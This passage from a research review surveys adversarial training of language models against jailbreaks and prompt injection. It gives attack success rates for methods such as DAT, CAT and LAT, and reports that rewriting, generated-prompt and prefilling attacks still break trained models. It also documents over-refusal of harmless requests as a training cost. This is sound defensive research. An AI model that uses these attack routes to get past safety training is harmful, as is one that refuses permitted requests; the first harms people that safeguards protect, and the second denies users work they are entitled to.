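Training on perturbations centered on paraphrases left 25.0% of requests open to at least one attack, compared with 37.5% when training used paraphrases and perturbations separately. The figure rose to 52.5% when training used a fixed set of attacks made for the original model instead of attacks updated as the model changed.

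Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that local training deals with the worst perturbation of each training prompt but doesn't cover natural prompts missing from the training set, such as translations or requests in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts that might lead to it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior, keep the 16 that work best on the model being trained, and run a form of CAT on those.

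The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviors. "Generated" refers to prompts from a diffusion model, and "random" to many random variations of a prompt.

| Training | Suffix | Rewriting | Random | Generated | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
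| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT and LAT did well against everything except the generated prompts, which look like ordinary language. Training on generated prompts without perturbations had nearly the opposite result, leaving the model vulnerable to random variations. The two kinds of training evidently address different weaknesses, so a model needs both.

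However, DAT's lead comes entirely from the generated prompts. On the other attacks in the table, it did about as well as CAT. The generated test prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, so they tested DAT on new harmful behaviors but not on a new style of attack.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also checked that the gain did not come from the extra data alone. Using 16 generated prompts per behavior instead of one cut the success rate of generated attacks from 54% to 22%. But a model trained on the 16 least effective prompts withstood only 39% of these attacks, compared with 78% for a model trained on the 16 most effective.

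Two other papers support the case for variety. *CHASE* (2026) reports that a model trained on a broad range of rewrites, which an attacker model discovered by trial and error, resisted five unfamiliar kinds of attack, while an otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of rewrites did not. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes LAT's limits to the narrow range of harmful behavior that its perturbations bring out, and reports better robustness from perturbations that don't aim at a particular harmful answer. Giving more weight to difficult examples can also help. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing this for a variant of CAT on Mistral-7B cut average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6%.

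### New attacks on the trained models

New attackers can succeed more often than published rates indicate. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) retested the released DAT models with several attacks. At least one attack succeeded on 47% of requests for Llama-3-8B and 44% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with the 36% and 18% that DAT's developers had reported. Most of the difference came from rewriting attacks, whose success rate rose from 8% to 38% on Llama and from 0% to 35% on Qwen.

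They also found signs that DAT had taught the Qwen model one stock reply more than a general habit of refusing. Across 100,000 responses to harmful requests, 99.66% were identical, and training had made other refusals less likely. If someone supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model no longer refused directly. It occasionally complied but more often stopped or produced a meaningless loop. This fits the training loss, which rewards a fixed safe answer from its first word and doesn't directly train the model to recover once an answer has started badly.

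Their alternative lets the model answer under a text attack, then trains it, token by token, towards what it would have written after the original request. This reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack worked to 14% for Qwen and 8% for Llama. The training included the same families of text attack as the test, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

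Internal perturbations have been less successful against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) inserted ten embeddings into such instructions and optimized those embeddings during training. It tested three positions and two attack lengths, and none of the six combinations improved on training with simple, fixed text attacks.

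Training on strong text attacks worked much better. For each example, Chen and colleagues searched 240 candidate injections and trained the model on the most effective one, using a new loss. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts each attempt to the model's responses, then succeeded on 8.8% of agent tasks within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% against the previous best defense of this kind. The new loss contributed to the improvement, but the stronger training attacks also helped without it in separate comparisons.

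### What the training costs

For language models, no single measure corresponds to clean accuracy. Adversarial training seems to lower their scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests only slightly, but it can make them answer far fewer harmless requests. In the *MixAT* comparison, CAT lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 60.8% to 58.0%. It also lowered the share of requests the model answered on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that can sound harmful, from 98.0% to 48.4%. The released LAT model answered 63.6% of the XSTest requests, and the MixAT model answered 40.0%.

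Xhonneux and colleagues explain how both results can be true. Knowledge tests usually leave out the special formatting that marks a chat, so a model can refuse most requests in a chat and still choose the right option in a test. The clearest example was the R2D2 model, which refused to tell a story when the request was a command, because the harmful requests in its training were also commands, but agreed when asked politely. It also complied with harmful requests when they were phrased politely. In the *MixAT* tests, the R2D2 model answered only 30% of 40 simple harmless requests, compared with 97.5% for a CAT model.

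The measured compliance rate also depends on which harmless requests are used. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests after LAT, but they used a different set of requests and detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. Figures from different groups are hard to compare even on XSTest, where the original Llama-3-8B scored 98%, 80% or 66% depending on who ran the test.

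Greater robustness often came with more refusals. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' training made Qwen2.5-14B safer than DAT did, but the model answered only 31.2% of XSTest requests, compared with 50.0% for DAT and 84.0% for the original model. It refused 68% of requests containing a word with both a harmless and a violent meaning, up from 8%. In one case, it called a question about ending a computer process inappropriate and then answered it.

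Training needs to push the model to keep answering, because refusing everything is an easy way to resist attacks. In a short training run on Llama-3-8B, Akhondzadeh and colleagues' model answered 75.6% of XSTest requests when training included ordinary conversations and none when it did not.

This training can also make a model's answers worse. In Fu and Wang's tests, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, while the best image classifiers lose only a few points of clean accuracy. Adding a penalty that evens out how strongly the embedding layer stretches different directions raised the win rate to 29.1%, with little change in robustness. The same penalty raised Vicuna-7B's win rate from 36.7% to 65.1%.

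Prompt injection may be an easier problem in this respect, because the model does not have to learn to refuse anything. It should ignore the hidden instruction and continue with the user's task. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of performance on nine benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

### How far the comparison with images goes

As with images, a larger training ε tends to make a language model more robust but less useful, and protection is weaker on inputs unlike the training data. Training with one-step attacks has caused fewer problems than it did with images. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a single large step per example and got about the same robustness as with ten steps, without the collapse seen in image classifiers.

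A small perturbation is harder to define for text than for images. Image researchers can agree on a test at 8/255, where most changes leave the picture's meaning intact. In text, replacing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, while a translation replaces every token and keeps the meaning. The embedding space has no standard limit either. DAT, for example, sets ε to infinity and limits the attack only by its number of steps.

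An unlimited embedding attack can still be a useful test, because an attacker who can add any embeddings to the end of a prompt can reproduce every text suffix of the same length. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) uses such attacks as "worst-case stress tests" and treats text attacks as the realistic threat. It also trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does the same, training a new attacker from scratch for each defended model.

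The goal also differs from that of an image classifier. A chatbot has a boundary too, between answering and refusing, so it will answer some prompts and refuse others that differ by only one token. But this is not a failure if neither prompt gets a harmful answer. The impossibility proof for classifiers therefore does not rule out a useful model that never gives harmful answers.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to establish that a model resists all text attacks, because searching over text is difficult. The released LAT version of Llama-3-8B had looked fairly robust in the *MixAT* tests, where at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests. But Akhondzadeh and colleagues used other requests and a different set of attacks, including generated prompts, and broke it on 96%.
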